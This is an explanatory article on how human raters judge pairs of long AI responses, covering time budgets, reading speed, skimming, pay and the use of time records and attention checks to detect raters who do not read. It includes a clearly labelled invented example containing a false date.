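# Reading burden, skimming and missed errors when people rate long AI responses

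## What raters of long responses are asked to do

Companies that build AI chat systems, and researchers who study those systems, pay people called raters to judge the systems' responses. Raters may be crowdworkers, contractors or experts in the subject. In one common version of the job, a rater sees a response pair (two responses to the same prompt) and records which is better. This record is called a preference label. Developers use thousands of preference labels to train new models, and researchers use them to rank models or to test other ways of judging them.

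Rating gets harder as responses get longer. A rater comparing two long responses, with more pairs waiting, can skim them (read only part of the text, or read too fast to take in each statement) and submit a label that looks the same as one given after careful reading. Choosing the longer response doesn't prove that a rater skimmed, since that response may be better, so the question here is whether raters read and checked the text.

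### One task from start to finish

Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, published the instructions for a complete rating task, which they used to build a benchmark of 2,205 response pairs in seven languages. Each of their 15 raters did five training examples, and a lead confirmed that they understood the task before they started. Raters then saw one item at a time, with an instruction such as "How do polar bears stay warm in Arctic winters?" above Response A and Response B.

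The rater reads the instruction and may reject the item if it is unclear, needs specialist knowledge, or would take more than 15 minutes to fact-check. Otherwise the rater reads both responses, looking for unsafe content, contradictions, factual slips and bad language. The rater then answers five questions about which response better follows the instruction, which is more human-like, which is more truthful, which is less harmful, and which is better overall. For each question, the rater chooses A, B, a tie or "I am not sure" and explains the choice in two or three sentences, then proofreads everything before submitting. The explanations come to roughly 150 words per pair. The whole task took 12 minutes per pair on average, and raters earned about $25 an hour.

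One of their published examples has the instruction "what is the name of chris tucker first movie". Response A names *House Party 3*, and Response B names *Friday*, then takes that back and names *Panther*. The rater looked it up, cited Wikipedia, preferred A on truthfulness and overall, and marked the other three criteria as ties. This example is very easy to check because neither response is longer than 60 words and they disagree on the only fact the question asks for.

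The details differ in other projects. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had over 40,000 pairs of responses rated on a six-step scale, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", with another option for pairs in which neither response is valid. Three to five raters judged each pair independently and gave a reason of 10 to 50 words. They could search the web but not use AI tools. Raters for *Cheems* (2025), a guide to building Chinese reward models, scored each response first, compared two responses directly only when the scores were equal, and highlighted the passages where they found problems.

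Projects differ most in what they tell raters about checking facts. Mikhailov and colleagues asked for fact-checking "when needed", and Wang and colleagues allowed it. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) paid one group 60 pence a pair to look for specific errors and check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They paid another group 30 pence to score overall quality by "whatever criteria you think are important", so those raters could follow their instructions without looking anything up.

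Anyone judging somebody else's labels needs the instructions the raters were given, but often cannot get them. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 284 recent language-technology papers in which people evaluated long generated text. Only about half included the raters' guidelines. Only 6% described any filtering of the data, such as dropping raters who failed attention checks (items with an obvious right answer).

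Raters can apply even clear guidelines differently. Mikhailov and colleagues translated the same 20 instructions into six languages and began with 200 pairs of responses in each. Judging by the final counts, raters rejected 114 of the Spanish pairs and none of the Urdu, Hindi or Yoruba ones. The responses differed between languages, which may explain some of the gap, but some raters still seem to have rejected pairs much more freely than others.

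### Where the label goes

The only record of the rater's 12 minutes is a row in a file with the prompt, the two responses, the choice and sometimes the reasons. Project staff usually clean the file before it is used. Wang and colleagues dropped every pair that any rater had marked as having no valid response. For each remaining pair, they took the three labels that agreed most closely, discarded the pair if those labels were more than two points apart, and otherwise averaged them.

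Discarding outlier labels is a sensible defence against careless raters, but it can also remove a careful rater's label. Suppose three of four raters skim a pair of responses and prefer the one with the tidier layout, while the fourth finds a serious error in it and prefers the other. The fourth rater's label is then discarded as the outlier.

In training, the labels feed a reward model, which is a model trained to predict which response people would prefer. The usual method, which Wang and colleagues used among others, gives every response a score *r* and sets the chance that people prefer A to B at

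P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When the two responses have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is one half, and it approaches 1 as A's score rises above B's. Training adjusts the scores so that the responses raters chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. The formula has no term for whether the rater checked anything, so careful and careless labels have equal weight in training.

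The next step, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a model to write responses that score well with a reward model or human raters. In Wang and colleagues' version, the model wrote four responses to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring responses more likely. Errors that raters regularly let pass can therefore affect what the model learns to write.

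Operators of public leaderboards also use labels, ranking models by how often people preferred each one's responses. Researchers use labels to decide whether a new system beats an old one and, increasingly, to test whether an AI system can stand in for human raters. Mikhailov and colleagues tested twelve AI judges this way, treating the human labels as correct. That scoring marks an AI judge wrong when it catches an error the human rater missed.

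### Why length adds work

Raters who compare two responses have twice as much response text to read. The English responses in *PRIMEAPE*, which came from models of 2023 and 2024, averaged about 240 words each, so a rater had to read nearly 500 words before judging a pair. In the data that Wang and colleagues collected, the average response was 1,695 characters long, and the conversation before it was 2,638. Two responses plus the conversation make about 6,000 characters, or roughly a thousand English words.

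The work of checking a response grows with its number of checkable claims, which are single statements that a rater can verify as true or false on their own. The following invented response explains how Britain came to own part of the Suez Canal and contains one false date.

> The Suez Canal joins the Mediterranean to the Red Sea, letting ships sail between Europe and Asia without going round Africa. Ferdinand de Lesseps, a French diplomat, led the company that built it. Digging began in 1859, and the canal opened in 1869. British ships soon made up most of the traffic, so the British government wanted a say in how the company ran the canal. It got one in 1882, when it bought the shares of Egypt's ruler, Ismail Pasha, who was deep in debt. Egypt took the canal over in 1956, under President Gamal Abdel Nasser.

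Britain bought the shares in 1875. The response has about a hundred words and a dozen or so checkable claims. The average response that Wang and colleagues collected is three times as long, so at the same density it would hold about 36 claims. Many responses are less dense (a poem may contain no checkable claims), but the number is plausible for factual prompts. Few raters would look up that many claims for one label, so they have to pick which ones to check.

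The rater also has to compare responses, which means holding one in mind while reading another that may cover different points in a different order. Hosking and colleagues knew of earlier work in which raters agreed best when they saw several outputs together, but they showed only two at a time because they expected five full outputs to overload people and make them lose interest.

Comparison can also help raters check facts when the responses disagree. If the other response in the Suez pair gives 1875, the rater can see which date to look up, as with the two Chris Tucker films. If the other response gives no year, the comparison gives the rater no reason to check the fourth paragraph. When both responses are long, more claims probably appear in only one of them, since each has room for extra details.

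### Three ways to miss one false date

Suppose the other response in the Suez pair is a correct paragraph that mentions no year, and three raters all prefer the longer response with the false date.

Rater one read the opening, saw that it was clear and on topic, glanced at the last paragraph and chose without reading the words "in 1882".

Rater two read every line. The date sounded right for a story about Victorian Britain and Egypt, and the rater did not look it up.

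Rater three did look it up. A search for Britain, Suez and 1882 brings up the British occupation of Egypt, which happened that year, and the rater took this as confirmation. An expert on the period might have caught the mistake without searching, because Ismail Pasha lost his throne in 1879 and could not have made the sale in 1882.

All three raters submit the same label. They may well give the same reason too, such as "Response A is accurate and gives more background", which takes little effort to write and doesn't require checking. The separate question about truthfulness is of limited help in telling them apart, because a tie is the natural answer both for a rater who checked both responses and found them sound and for one who checked neither. Raters in *PRIMEAPE* called 72% of pairs a tie on truthfulness, with rates from 28% in Yoruba to 99% in Spanish. Real differences between the responses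 must explain part of that range, but differences in checking could also contribute.

A rater can find an error and still be right to prefer the response that contains it. Wang and colleagues told their raters to weigh the overall effect of a response's mistakes instead of counting them. In their example, a response that names the right winner of a football final but gets the date and city wrong is better than one that gets the date and city right but names the wrong winner. A fourth rater who spotted 1882, thought it a small slip in a useful answer and chose the longer response would have done the job properly. So a preference for a response with an error is not enough to show that the rater missed the error.

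The distinction matters mainly because the remedies differ. Someone who did not read needs less text or more time. Someone who read without checking may need only to be told to check and to be paid for doing so. A rater whose check failed had enough time, and would have done better with a reliable source or some knowledge of the subject. A project manager who sees only that the label is wrong cannot tell which remedy is needed.

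### Satisficing

Survey researchers studied a similar problem long before there were chat systems to rate. To answer a survey question well, a person has to understand it, search their memory, weigh what they recall, and match their judgment to one of the available answers. In *Satisficing*, Krosnick and Alwin (1987) examined the idea that people often settle for a satisfactory answer when a better one would take a lot of thought and motivation. Krosnick (1991), in *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures*, described two forms of this behaviour, known as satisficing. In the first, the respondent goes through all the steps, but incompletely or with a bias, and tends to take the first answer that seems acceptable. In the second, the respondent answers without searching memory or weighing anything. Satisficing should be more common when the question is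 hard, and less common among people who have more cognitive skill or care more about the answer. Survey studies have found some support for these predictions.

Rating a pair of long responses seems likely to encourage satisficing. Hosking and colleagues make a similar point about people who rate AI responses, saying that they look for shortcuts and so are more likely to judge fluency than facts, which take more effort to check. This was a premise of their study, not a result, but one of their findings is consistent with it. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their raters reached 0.94 on whether a response refused the request and only 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error. Hosking and colleagues attribute the gap partly to effort. Factual errors are also harder to judge even for raters who try hard, so the gap doesn't show how much of the disagreement comes from shortcuts.

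The analogy is limited because Krosnick was writing about attitudes, on which the respondent is the only authority, whereas a date is true or false regardless of what the rater thinks. Survey respondents are also mostly volunteers with little at stake, while a paid rater may lose the work if a reviewer finds bad labels. That risk could lead raters to work more carefully or to get better at writing reasons that sound careful.

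The Suez rater who skipped the paragraph and the one who let the date go by were both satisficing. The third, whose search went wrong, is a doubtful case because they made the effort to search but stopped at the first result that seemed to fit. Satisficing can also come from time limits rather than laziness. Some raters report that projects cap the minutes for each task, which may leave a rater who wants to check everything with no other way to finish.

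## How much time reading and checking take, and what time limits and pay change

Even a conscientious rater has to work less carefully when time runs out. Whoever sets the limit can estimate in advance how much careful work it allows, using the number of words on the screen and a few assumptions about how long each step takes.

### The time budget

A task's time budget is the number of minutes a rater needs to read, check claims and decide:

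time = (words in both responses ÷ reading speed) + (claims checked × minutes per check) + minutes to decide

A manager who already has a fixed limit can rearrange this to find how many checks fit:

claims checked = (time limit − words ÷ reading speed − minutes to decide) ÷ minutes per check

The best single estimate of reading speed comes from *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019), which combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. At that speed, a rater would need 4.2 minutes to read two 500-word responses. With a 15-minute limit and one minute to decide, 9.8 minutes would remain, enough for nine one-minute checks.

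The two responses could easily contain 50 checkable claims. The Suez response with the false date had about a dozen in a hundred words, and at that rate these two would contain about 120, but many long responses have more explanation and advice and fewer bare facts. Nine checks would cover 18% of the 50 claims, and checking all of them would take about 55 minutes.

If the rater picked claims to check at random, a single false claim would have an 18% chance of being picked. Sensible raters do better because they check the claims that look doubtful or matter most, and one search can sometimes settle several claims. This helps less with errors that look plausible, such as "1882", which most people would see no reason to look up.

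The one minute per check is a guess, and the estimate depends heavily on it. Confirming a film's release year may take 20 seconds, while checking a claim about drug doses or state law can take ten minutes or more. The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others fixed.

| Change to the example | Minutes left for checking | Claims checked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8 | 9 of 50 |
| Rater reads 175 words a minute | 8.3 | 8 of 50 |
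| Rater reads 300 words a minute | 10.7 | 10 of 50 |
| Each check takes 30 seconds | 9.8 | 19 of 50 |
| Each check takes 3 minutes | 9.8 | 3 of 50 |
| Deciding and writing reasons takes 4 minutes | 6.8 | 6 of 50 |
| Limit is 30 minutes | 24.8 | 24 of 50 |
| Limit is 5 minutes | none | 0 of 50 |
| Responses are 250 words each | 11.9 | 11 of 25 |
| Responses are 1,000 words each | 5.6 | 5 of 100 |

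Reading speed makes little difference to how many checks a rater can do. Going from 175 to 300 words a minute, a range that covers most adults, adds two. The time per check matters far more, so a manager with an afternoon for this should time a few raters as they look things up.

When raters have 15 minutes, doubling both responses from 500 to 1,000 words cuts the share of claims they check from 18% to 5%. At about 1,670 words each, reading and deciding take all 15 minutes.

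A time limit based on the average pair can be far too short for long pairs. Suppose half of a project's pairs have 400 words each and the other half have 2,000. In 15 minutes, a rater can check 12 of the about 20 claims in a short pair, but only 5 of the about 100 in a long one.

The example leaves out the prompt and any earlier conversation. With those included, the average pair in Wang and colleagues' data would take over four minutes to read, although its responses were fairly short. Mikhailov and colleagues' raters spent 12 minutes on an average pair. Reading the English responses would take about two minutes, and writing the 150 words of explanation would take another five if they wrote 30 words a minute, which is another guess. That leaves five minutes for everything else, including any searching. Even in a project with good pay and short responses, raters probably had time for only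 a few checks.

Full checking is expensive. At the $25 an hour those raters earned, a 15-minute label costs $6.25 and a 55-minute label about $23, or about $69 per pair with three raters. Few projects will pay that for thousands of pairs, so most have to accept partial checking. They can still tell raters which claims to check, or divide the claims among several raters, instead of leaving the choice to a hurried rater.

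### Reading speed when looking for mistakes

The figure of 238 words a minute is lower than the 300 that textbooks often give. Brysbaert traced the higher number to studies with easy texts, short passages and strong students. For example, the ten readers in one influential table closely match ten Massachusetts Institute of Technology undergraduates in an earlier study. Brysbaert also found that older adults and people reading English as a second language read more slowly, which matters to projects that hire people around the world to judge English text.

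A rater may need to read more slowly than someone reading for general understanding. Carver, a reading researcher whose work Brysbaert reviews, proposed that people read at different speeds for different purposes. He put ordinary reading at 300 words a minute, learning a text well enough to pass a multiple-choice test at 200, and memorising it at 138. He put skimming for ideas at 450 and scanning for particular words at 650. Rating a pair of responses seems closer to learning than to ordinary reading, since the rater has to remember the claims in the first response while reading the second. Brysbaert thinks Carver's figure for ordinary reading is somewhat high, and if so, the other figures may be too.

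Some old reading tests come closer to a rater's job, because students had to find and mark the one word in each short paragraph that made no sense. In one example, a person goes downtown to buy shoes and realizes at home that they forgot to go to the flower shop. Students read about 309 words a minute on easy paragraphs and 212 on a test with college-level paragraphs. On another test, students averaged 154 words a minute in 1928 and 130 in 1978.

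The harder tests also lasted longer, so the difficulty of spotting the odd word can't explain the whole drop in speed. Tinker, the psychologist who favoured the easy version, objected to the hard ones because readers had to trade speed for accuracy, which suggested that the odd words were too hard to notice in normal reading. Although this is a flaw in a test of reading speed, rating projects should worry about the same problem. At 130 words a minute, the 1,000 words in the example take 7.7 minutes, which leaves time for six checks.

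### What skimming costs

Raters who try to save time by reading much faster than normal will probably understand less. Rayner, Schotter and colleagues (2016) reviewed the research on speed reading in *So Much to Read, So Little Time* and concluded that people lose understanding at such speeds. The eyes take in only a little text at each stop and need time to move to the next. According to Brysbaert, the review explains why nobody can read more than 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding.

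At Carver's skimming speed of 450 words a minute, the 1,000 words take 2.2 minutes instead of 4.2, which saves enough time for two more checks. Raters save far more time by reading normally and looking nothing up, which cuts the task from about 14 minutes to about 5. A five-minute time on this task therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the rater skimmed.

It is harder to measure what skimmers lose, and experiments disagree about it. *Text Skimming* (Duggan and Payne, 2009) reviews several experiments on short texts. In one, Masson had people read texts of 400 to 1,000 words at different speeds and then judge statements about them. As people read faster, their memory for main ideas, minor details and inferences fell by roughly the same amount. In another, Dyson and Haselgrove had people read texts of about 500 words at normal speed or roughly twice as fast. The fast readers did worse on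 later questions, and readers at both speeds remembered general information better than specific details. The texts in these experiments are about as long as the responses in the example, and the results offer little sign that skimmers can pick out the parts that matter.

Duggan and Payne suspected that skimming would work better on longer texts. They gave 32 students two magazine articles of just over 3,000 words each, one on hypnosis and one on attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, with a little over five minutes per article. Reading a whole article in that time would have required 600 words a minute. Each student skimmed one article and was given only the first or second half of the other to read at normal speed. The students then judged 54 statements about each article as true or false.

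Skimmers recognised 83% of the true statements about main ideas, compared with 67% for people who had read half the text, and both groups wrongly accepted a little under 30% of the false ones. For less important details, skimmers recognised more of the true statements (70% against 61%) but also accepted more of the false ones (40% against 32%), so overall they were no better at telling true details from false.

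This fits the worry about raters quite well, because a skimmer can learn what a response is about and still have a poor grasp of its details, where errors often are. In this experiment, skimming also made people more inclined to answer "True", which would be a problem in fact-checking. That effect may not be reliable, since it did not appear in a later experiment with the same kind of task.

Unlike these students, who judged statements from memory, raters can look back at the response. That doesn't help much if nothing seemed odd on the first reading, but the experiment didn't test this. The students also weren't asked to find errors, and the articles weren't supposed to contain any.

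In a second experiment, Duggan and Payne tracked students' eyes while they skimmed. The students spent more time on early pages, on paragraphs near the top of each page and on the first half of each paragraph. Duggan and Payne explain this as satisficing, in which the reader stays with a paragraph while it keeps yielding useful information, then jumps to the start of the next one. If raters skim the same way, they are most likely to miss an error in the last sentence of a paragraph near the end of a response.

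When the comparison group in the same experiment read the first or second half of every paragraph, skimming had no advantage, even for main ideas. Skimmers may therefore do well more because they sample the whole text than because they find the important parts. Duggan and Payne later reanalysed the eye movements in *Skim reading by satisficing* and concluded that readers could direct their attention to the most important information, and that this improved their memory of the text. Even if that is right, a rater needs a different skill, because a factual error may be in a sentence that a skimmer would consider unimportant.

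Time pressure can also change which text people read. In *Adaptive browsing* (Wilkinson, Reader and Payne, 2012), learners who had less time with a set of texts spent more of it on the easier ones. Hurried raters might likewise spend too little time on the harder of two responses, but this is a guess, because the learners were choosing what to study.

### What raters say about their time

Raters for Google's models have described time limits that leave little room for reading and checking. Alba (2023), in the Bloomberg story *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, interviewed people who checked the chatbot's answers through outside companies such as Appen and Accenture. Some earned as little as $14 an hour. Documents they shared with Bloomberg showed deadlines as short as three minutes for auditing an answer, and the answers could be about medication doses or state laws.

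A rater who has three minutes and spends one of them deciding can read 476 words in the other two, with no time left to check anything. That may be fine for a short answer to a simple question, and Alba doesn't say how long the answers with the shortest deadlines were. Wen and colleagues (2024) also set a three-minute limit for some raters in a model-training experiment, so the figure doesn't come only from news reporting.

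The contractors' instructions said that answers should not contain inaccurate or misleading information, but told raters to judge this from "current knowledge or quick web search". Raters judging helpfulness did not need to do a "rigorous fact check". One sample answer, about Michael Jackson, gave the release date of *Moonwalker* as 1983 instead of 1988, and the instructions called this error minor. That could be a sensible judgement about one date, but it also suggests to a rater with three minutes left that dates are not worth looking up.

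In response to several of these complaints, Google said some workers worried about accuracy may have been assigned to judge something else, such as tone or presentation. It also said that ratings don't directly affect what its models write and that it has other ways of improving accuracy. Ed Stackhouse, an Appen worker who had written to Congress about the speed of the work, said automated systems flagged people for taking too long. Google disputed this and said Appen handled performance reviews. Appen did not respond to Bloomberg.

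The *Guardian* reported in September 2025 that raters of Google's models had their timer cut from 30 minutes to 15, with about 500 words to read per response. If the task involved two responses, the time left after reading fell from enough for 24 one-minute checks to enough for nine. Nine checks may be enough if managers have chosen the right ones, but a worker who gets a shorter timer and no new instructions has to decide what to drop.

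Complaints like these are not limited to Google's projects. Between April and July 2025, the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 people in the US who do data work for AI companies. Some rated AI responses, while others judged search results or moderated content. Their report, *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, found that 69% of all respondents had to meet an average estimated time for each task, and more than half of those said it was often too short to do the task accurately.

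More than 60% of respondents said that they skipped tasks or passed them on at least occasionally because the estimated time was too short, and 33% did so frequently every week. Raters are most likely to skip long and difficult pairs, so the finished dataset may contain too few of them, even if the remaining work is excellent. Some of those it does contain may have been labeled only by raters who were willing to guess.

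The interviews show how a time estimate can lower hourly pay. A worker at Telus, a company that supplies raters, described having five minutes to review a video that might last three hours. Anyone who took ten minutes would be paid for five. At the survey's median wage of $15 an hour, taking the extra time to work more carefully would reduce pay to $7.50 an hour. A former worker on Outlier, another platform, had five minutes to read an essay, grade it and write feedback. This worker said that on some other projects, tasks that ran over the time limit expired and paid nothing.

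None of these accounts shows how accurate the labels were, because nobody compared them with verified answers. Most of the survey's respondents found it through social media or worker networks, and people with complaints may have been more likely to respond. The contractors Bloomberg spoke to might have done good work even in three minutes, and thirty minutes would not have guaranteed it. The documents confirm the short deadlines, and the arithmetic shows that they would leave little time to check long responses. Finding out whether short deadlines make the labels less accurate requires an experiment.

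### When a time limit does no harm

In at least one experiment, time limits improved people's judgements. Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, asked crowdworkers whether documents were relevant to a given topic and compared their answers with editorial judgements. They found that they could cut the time, and so the cost, without losing quality. The best results came when workers had 25 to 30 seconds per document.

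Crowdworkers with 30 seconds per document did better than those with more time, though they probably read only part of each document unless the documents were very short. At 238 words a minute, a person can read about 120 words in 30 seconds. Perhaps the limit kept people's attention on the task, or stopped them from abandoning a correct first impression.

Skimming research suggests why this might not carry over to fact-checking. Duggan and Payne's skimmers retained the main idea, which is roughly what someone needs to decide whether a document is about a topic. Raters can answer some questions about AI responses the same way, such as whether a response addresses the question or refuses it. A short limit may be harmless for those questions, and a project that asks nothing else could save a lot of money. But a rater who doesn't know whether a date in the fifth sentence is right needs time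 to look it up, however focused they are.

Allen and colleagues, in a paper on searching under time pressure, report that a medical search system improved the accuracy of people's clinical decisions by 32% when they had more time, but by only 6% as time pressure increased. The decisions were medical and the account is second-hand, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about rating chat responses. But a drop would be expected in work that depends on looking things up, because people need time to read what they find.

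Some raters can also work quickly without working badly. *Crowd worker strategies in relevance judgment tasks* (2020) used interviews, surveys and logs of clicks and keystrokes to study how highly experienced crowdworkers judge relevance. It found common shortcuts that made the work faster and raised the workers' hourly earnings. A time limit that is hard for a newcomer might be comfortable for someone who has done thousands of tasks. But these shortcuts save clicking and typing, and even an experienced rater still has to read a 1,000-word response.

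A project manager can learn much about the effect of time limits from a small trial. Raters are randomly assigned limits of, say, 5, 15 and 30 minutes to judge response pairs with verified answers, and their accuracy is compared. If accuracy rises with the limit, the shorter limits are reducing it. If it stays flat, raters may already have had enough time, or they may not be using the extra minutes, so it helps to record how long they took. The trial should include long pairs and questions about factual accuracy, because a flat result on short, easy pairs would be unsurprising.

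### What pay changes

Giving raters time to check does little good if checking lowers their hourly pay. Suppose a project pays $6.25 for each 1,000-word pair, based on 15 minutes of work at $25 an hour. A rater who reads both responses and makes nine checks earns about that rate. One who reads both and checks nothing finishes in just over five minutes and earns about $72 an hour. This gives even diligent raters a reason to skip checks.

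Paying more per task doesn't obviously fix the problem. Mason and Watts (2009), in *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*, paid online workers different amounts for simple tasks such as putting traffic-camera images in order of time. Better-paid workers did more tasks but were no more accurate. Mason and Watts thought this was because people who earned more also came to believe their work was worth more, and so felt no better rewarded than people on lower pay. In a second experiment, with word puzzles, paying for each finished puzzle produced better work for less money than paying for each word found.

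Ho, Slivkins and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, ran randomised experiments in which crowdworkers could earn a bonus for good work. Bonuses improved results on some tasks, including proofreading, but had no effect on others. They argued that bonuses help when a person who tries harder can do the task better. The bonus had to be big enough for workers to care about, but the exact standard for earning it mattered less. They also noticed that crowdworkers treat ordinary pay as partly a reward for quality, because they believe someone might reject bad work.

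Checking a long response is a lot like proofreading, because people who keep looking usually find more mistakes. This suggests that bonuses could improve fact-checking when raters have the time and a good source to check against. The comparison is weaker where expertise matters, because extra pay won't help a rater find a mistake in a proof they can't follow. Typos are also visible on the page, whereas finding the error in the Suez response requires opening another source and reading the right part of it.

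Extra pay probably does least for questions about tone, style or general helpfulness, which raters can answer after one ordinary reading.

Hosking and colleagues paid one group of raters twice as much as the other but also gave the two groups different instructions, so any difference between them could come from the pay or the instructions.

A bonus for accuracy also requires a known right answer. Projects without verified answers may instead reward agreement with other raters. If most raters skim and miss an error, they get the bonus and a rater who reports the error does not. Raters also need to know what earns the bonus, and only 14% of respondents to the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey said the standards for staying in good standing at work were completely clear.

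Paying for each error found has the opposite risk, because a rater who earns 50 cents per error has a reason to report correct claims as wrong, especially when nobody checks the reports. A project that pays this way should deduct something for each false report, and keep the deduction small enough that raters still report errors they are fairly sure of but can't prove in the time they have.

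## Telling from time records and attention checks whether raters read

A manager who has given raters enough time and fair pay still needs to know whether they read the responses. Rating software can log how long each task stays open, and dividing the number of words on the screen by that time gives a rough estimate of how fast a rater would have had to read. An implausibly high speed can show that a rater did not read everything, but a plausible speed can't show that they did, because someone can keep a pair of responses open for ten minutes and look at very little of it.

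### Implied reading speed

The calculation is:

implied reading speed = words shown ÷ (time logged − time spent answering)

The word count includes the prompt and any earlier conversation the rater had not seen before. A manager can estimate the answering time by filling in the form a few times without reading anything. If the rater spent some of the remaining time checking facts or being distracted, they read faster than the calculated speed. A high calculated speed is therefore strong evidence that the rater skipped text, but a normal one is only weak evidence that they read it.

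*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) gives enough detail to estimate how fast raters would have had to read. Seven undergraduates compared 60 pairs of AI-written stories and answered six questions about each pair, such as which story was more engaging. The median time per pair was 108 seconds for the fastest rater and 418 for the slowest. The stories averaged about 534 words, so reading both in full in those times would require about 593 and 153 words a minute, with no time left for answering.

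If each of the six answers took five seconds, the fastest rater had 78 seconds left for reading and would have had to read about 820 words a minute to finish both stories, compared with Carver's figure of 450 for skimming. This rater's median time was 108 seconds per pair, so half of the pairs took that long or less. The slowest rater could have read both stories at an average speed in four and a half minutes, leaving two and a half minutes for the answers.

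The paper rules out the possibility that the fastest rater already knew the stories, since no rater read the same story twice. Raters would have recognised some of the 20 premises, because each came up in three pairs, but a premise is only a few sentences long.

The researchers noticed the outlier but kept the labels, explaining that this rater was an English major and professional reader, used to reading a lot of text, who kept a steady pace with no sign of rushing. They also recalculated the results with each rater removed in turn. Removing the fastest rater changed the share of votes for the newer "reasoning" models by 0.2 to 1.9 points, depending on the question. Removing some slower raters changed it by up to 4.1 points.

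The first reason is plausible up to a point, since a professional reader may well be able to choose between two short stories without reading every word. But even if skimming was good enough, 820 words a minute is still not a believable speed for full reading. A steady pace isn't evidence of full reading either, because a rater who skims every pair also has a steady pace.

The removal test measures how unusual a rater's votes are. Overall, 55.2% of votes went to the reasoning models. A rater who voted at random would have chosen them about 50% of the time, and would pass the test because removing that rater from the group of seven would move the result by only (55.2 − 50) ÷ 6, or 0.9 points. Removing the rater who chose the reasoning models 80% of the time moved the result by 4.1 points, though that rater may have read every word.

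None of this shows that the fastest rater's preferences were bad, since there is no right answer about which story is more engaging. The same record would be much more worrying in a project that asked raters to find false dates. Every rater earned $100 for the 60 pairs, so the fastest, who averaged 131 seconds a pair, made about $46 an hour, and the slowest made roughly $14.

### Setting a threshold

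A manager can reasonably look more closely at a rater who reads faster than Carver's 450 words a minute, and can safely assume that a rater above 1,000 skipped text. For a 1,000-word pair with a form that takes half a minute, these speeds give total times of 163 and 90 seconds. Both thresholds are rough. A project can set a better one by asking a few trusted people to read some pairs in full, testing them on the details, and using the speed of the fastest one who does well.

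A cut-off in words per minute works better than one in seconds, because a two-minute minimum would flag honest raters on pairs of 100 words and let almost anyone through on pairs of 2,000. A manager should also judge a rater on 20 or more tasks, since one fast label proves little. For example, if one response refuses a reasonable request and the other answers it, a rater can sensibly choose after a few lines.

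When pairs vary in length, comparing a rater's times on short and long pairs gives a reading speed without a guess at the answering time. Suppose a rater takes 2.5 minutes on pairs of 400 words and 4 minutes on pairs of 1,000. On the longer pairs, the rater appears to read at a normal 250 words a minute. But the extra 600 words took only 1.5 more minutes, which is 400 words a minute, and the other 1.5 minutes of each task went on things that don't depend on length. If a rater's times hardly rise with length, the rater is not reading the extra text. Raters who check more facts in longer responses will look slower on this measure, so it can miss people who skim but is unlikely to mistake careful checkers for skimmers. It wouldn't have worked on the stories because they were all about the same length.

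Some projects enforce a minimum time. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez et al., 2026) required crowdworkers to spend at least 90 seconds on each conversation with a chatbot. This may encourage reading, but anyone who would have finished in 40 seconds now has to wait, so the time record no longer identifies them.

### How time records mislead

**Idle tabs.** A rater who goes to lunch with a task open may log 50 minutes. Using the median corrects for this if it happens occasionally, but not if a rater skims for one minute and watches a video for five on every task. Software can stop timing when the rater leaves the page, but then it also leaves out time spent looking up a date. It is better to record time on the page and time away separately. In a project that requires fact-checking, a rater who never leaves the page has probably looked nothing up, unless they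 use a second device.

**Familiar text.** In the study by Hosking and colleagues, each response appeared in pairs with responses from other models. A rater in such a project who gets two pairs that share a response has already read half of the second pair and can honestly finish it faster. Counting only the words that are new to that rater corrects for this.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 crowdworkers to check figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from ten company emissions tables. Workers spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each of the others. Practice probably explains some of the drop, but every worker saw the same three tables first, so those tables may have been harder. If practice explains the drop, a minimum time based on people's first few tasks will be too strict for experienced raters.

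In the same experiment, time spent had almost no correlation with accuracy (below 0.04). Workers averaged 55 seconds both on the tables they got right and on those they got wrong. Slower workers were more accurate in a statistical model that adjusted for age, attitudes to AI and other factors, but the raw correlation was far too weak for a manager to judge one person's labels by how long they took.

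A rater can paste both responses into a chatbot, ask which is better, and copy out the verdict with a fluent reason. If the rater does this slowly, the time record looks normal. Wang and colleagues banned AI tools, but a ban doesn't reveal who ignored it. Software can record whether a rater typed or pasted a reason, although some honest raters draft in another program. A short conversation about a recent label may reveal more, because someone who read the responses can usually remember what was wrong with the one they rejected.

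### What other checks can catch

The three raters who let the false Suez date through are a useful test of the alternatives. Skipping the 20-word sentence with the date saves about five seconds, so a total time would never reveal the skip. The table gives the likely result of each check.

| Check | Rater one: skipped the sentence | Rater two: read it, looked nothing up | Rater three: looked it up, misread the result |
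|---|---|---|---|
| Total time | No sign | No sign | No sign |
| Attention check | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Same pair again later | Probably the same choice | Probably the same choice | Probably the same choice |
| Time per paragraph | A gap, if the skipped part is long enough | No sign | No sign |
| Eye or mouse tracking | Shows the unread words | No sign | No sign |
| Quotation from a set part of the text | May force the rater to read it | Passes | Passes |
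| Link to the source used | Missing | Missing | Present, so a reviewer can open it |

Most of these checks test whether a rater read the response, so they can't help with the second rater, who read every line. Asking for a source is the only check that distinguishes the second rater from the third.

### Attention checks and repeated items

Hosking and colleagues used a common attention check, sometimes replacing one response in a pair with a response to a different prompt. Raters marked the mismatched response down more than 97% of the time, and the researchers concluded that the vast majority of raters were paying attention. But in a second experiment with a similar set-up, raters reported fewer factual errors than the researchers found when they carefully checked a sample themselves.

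The two results are compatible because a rater can pass the attention checks after reading very little. If the prompt is about changing a tyre and the response is about knitting, one sentence of the response is enough to notice the mismatch. A rater can pass every such check and skip the other 480 words of each response.

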